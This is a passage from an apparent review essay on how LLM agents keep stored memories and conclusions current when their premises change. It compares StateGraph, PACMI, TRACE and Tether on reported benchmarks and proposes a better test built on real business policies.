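*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, another preprint (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), describes StateGraph, which checks whether a conclusion has other support. A language model first proposes links between stored statements. For each link, it then assesses whether the conclusion would still hold if the premise failed and all the other evidence stayed the same. For the shop, it would assess whether the approval rule would still hold if refunds became reversible. If the conclusion would fail, the link is strict. If the premise only contributes some support, or if other support is already on record, the link is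 weak. When a premise later fails, StateGraph withdraws the conclusion only if the link is strict and no independent support has appeared since. If the link is weak, it at most warns that the conclusion is uncertain.

The researchers tested StateGraph on 50 cases they wrote themselves. Its F₁ score for finding conclusions that should no longer stand was 79.5%, compared with 64.3% for their version of CUPMem, the memory system that Chao and colleagues built alongside *STALE*. Removing the check for other support raised the rate of wrongly withdrawn conclusions from 5.2% to 21.0%.

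The evidence has serious gaps. The researchers did not keep a record of how many times they ran each test, and they left out their results on agents' actions because they could no longer reconstruct them. The same model proposes links, tests them and looks for other support, so one misunderstanding could affect all three steps. StateGraph proposed only 62.5% of the true links. Its reported rate of missed withdrawals was surprisingly low at 10.8%, although some of the links it missed led to conclusions that remained valid anyway.

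### Current, doubtful or historical

A record can be wrong as a guide to action but right as history. If a customer asks why a refund took three days last year, the agent needs the old approval rule. *PACMI* therefore gives each record one of four ratings:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Active | Supports current decisions |
| Needs verification | Depends on something that has changed |
| Historical only | Useful mainly for questions about the past |
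| Superseded | Newer evidence has replaced it |

In an example from Wang and colleagues, a hotel that an agent planned to book turns out to be full. The record that rooms were available becomes superseded, the claim it supported needs verification, and the decision based on that claim becomes historical. For the shop, the same pattern would mark the refund rule as needing verification, which seems right. But it might mark the help page as historical while managers were still approving large refunds, and customers would get the wrong advice.

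PACMI answered 99% of 300 questions correctly, and the best alternative answered 90%. Most of this advantage came from a check that warns the model when a question relies on an outdated fact. On 100 questions of that kind, PACMI made 3 errors with the check and 50 without it. Removing the step that follows links to other records had a smaller effect. Errors on the full set rose from 3 to 11, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.0574).

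Each case had only six earlier memories, and the model usually received five records, almost always including the new evidence, so the test was poorly suited to showing the value of links. It does support keeping old records. A system that rewrote its memories after each change answered only 42% of the historical questions correctly, compared with 100% for PACMI.

Yiqi Wang is the first author of the papers on Tether, StateGraph and PACMI, and several co-authors overlap, so their findings aren't fully independent.

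### Checking memories when an agent returns

An agent could also wait until it needs its memories and then look for changes that affect them. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that leaves a shared project and returns after others have changed it. In the paper's example, the agent's travel itinerary was correct when it left, but its colleagues have since replaced the hotel and the train now leaves at a different time.

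TRACE first removes memories that the team has explicitly replaced. A language model then searches the events from the agent's absence for any that might undermine the remaining memories, and a second step examines each possible conflict. The agent gets back only the memories that pass, along with its unfinished obligations. If these memories don't cover what the agent needs for its work, TRACE blocks the agent's return or makes it start afresh.

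Xiong and colleagues ran three tests, each with three models:

- When the updates were explicit, TRACE brought no consistent improvement.
- On the harder *STALE* scenarios, where a change affects something else indirectly, it scored 18.5 to 27.5 percentage points higher than the best of five simpler methods.
- In a test of conflicting information within a team, it kept 92.6–98.3% of the valid information and rejected 98.4–99.5% of the invalid information.

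Better filtering didn't always produce better answers. In the team test, Qwen answered 94.3% of questions correctly with TRACE and 96.4% when it started with an empty memory. An empty memory is safe if the agent can find everything again in the shared project, but the shop's agent couldn't recover the managers' reasons that way.

Checking late gets harder as changes accumulate. In a smaller comparison on *STALE*, TRACE's accuracy fell from 73.3% in the early group of episodes to 43.3% in the late group, where absences were longer, and its token use roughly doubled. CUPMem, which revises memories as new information arrives, scored 80.6% overall, compared with 58.9% for TRACE, but used about four times as many tokens. For the shop, checking the policy whenever the provider sends an email may be more reliable than having each new session catch up on a year of emails.

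### Real security notices

Wang and colleagues ran the test that comes closest to real documents in these studies, replaying 24 vulnerability notices for libraries in the programming language Go. The dependencies between the libraries were real, but they invented the services built on the libraries and the rule for deciding what should fail. Tether captured 99.4% of the links from the libraries' own dependency files.

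When the user forwarded a notice and asked the agent to check the library again, the agent with separate facts in memory published 62% of the objects that failed because of something upstream, while the agent with Tether published none. When the user mentioned the notice only in passing, the message gave a range of affected versions, and the model often failed to record which stored versions fell within it. The agent then published about two-thirds of the directly affected versions with either memory.

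Tether still published no objects with a failure upstream, but that was because the store already contained a newer, corrected version of each library, which triggered a check. Without that trigger, it published 54% of them. The links were nearly perfect, but they helped only when something in the store marked the premise as failed. The provider's email would pose the same problem for the refund rule.

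### Would this work on policies?

The shop's policy doesn't list its premises the way software projects often list their dependencies in a file. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test Tether on dependencies that a model must infer. StateGraph does infer them, but if it found each true link 62.5% of the time, independently, it would find both the link from the provider's terms to the rule and the link from the rule to the help page only 39% of the time (0.625²). A model can also invent a premise, and the shop would then review a rule because of an unrelated change.

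FALLOUT also has a verification tool that always gives the right answer, whereas the shop's managers have to decide for themselves whether the refund rule still makes sense. False alarms would waste their time, so a system that is efficient for software could be a nuisance for the shop.

A useful test would start with real policies whose owners can still explain them. The owners would list the premises of each rule and say whether any one of them would be enough to justify the rule. Researchers would store the rules in three forms: with the premises beside each rule, with the premises in separate documents such as minutes, and with no premises. A model would have to link the rules to their premises without seeing the owners' list.

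The researchers would next give the system real announcements from suppliers, insurers and regulators, in their original wording. Some should invalidate a rule, some should remove one of a rule's two independent reasons, and some should be irrelevant. The rules' owners would decide in advance which rules should be reconsidered after each announcement. The researchers would mainly measure how many of those rules the system finds, how many others it flags, and whether the agent keeps applying a rule until its owner changes it.

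The comparison should include a strong model that reads the entire policy collection whenever an announcement arrives. The shop's 100 rules with full records come to fewer than 20,000 words, which easily fits in a modern context window. If that model found nearly all the affected rules without stored reasons, the shop wouldn't need links. If it found them only when it had the reasons, the shop should keep the minutes but could still do without links. Links would be worth maintaining if they exposed affected rules that this model missed, or if the collection became too large to reread every time.
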